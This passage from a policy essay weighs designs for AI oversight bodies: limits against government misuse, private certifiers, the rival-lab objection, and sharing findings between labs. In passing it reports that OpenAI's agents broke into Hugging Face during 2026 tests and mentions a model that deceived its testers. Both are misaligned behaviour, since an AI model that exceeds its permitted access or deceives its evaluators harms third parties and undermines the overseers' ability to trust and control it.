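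A government might use the oversight body for its own ends. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions on Claude, and officials with influence over such a body could have used it to make the same demand. To limit this risk, the charter could let the body delay or restrict a model but not order a company to release one or remove a safeguard. Officials could still use the body to hold back a company they disliked, which is a reason to publish the grounds for each halt and let a court hear a challenge within days.

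Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize and oversee private organizations that would certify developers that chose to take part. A certified lab would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would presumably lose that protection if it lost its certificate, so the certifier would control something the lab valued. However, labs could shop around for the most lenient certifier, as companies have sometimes done with auditors.

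The hardest objection is that one lab's restraint may only help its rivals. This objection is strongest when competitors will soon offer the same dangerous ability, because a halt then adds a few weeks of safety while the careful lab loses part of its lead. If the danger comes from the lab's own model or procedures, the objection is much weaker. If OpenAI had stopped its tests after the early warnings in 2026, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever Google or Anthropic was doing.

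An oversight body at one company can't do much alone about dangers that all the labs share. It could ask for a common trigger that also binds the company's competitors, perhaps as part of the minimum standards due in January under the White House accord. It could also tell the other labs' overseers what it had found. That would require an exception to the redaction rules, because a description of how a model deceived its testers may contain hints about how to build a better model.
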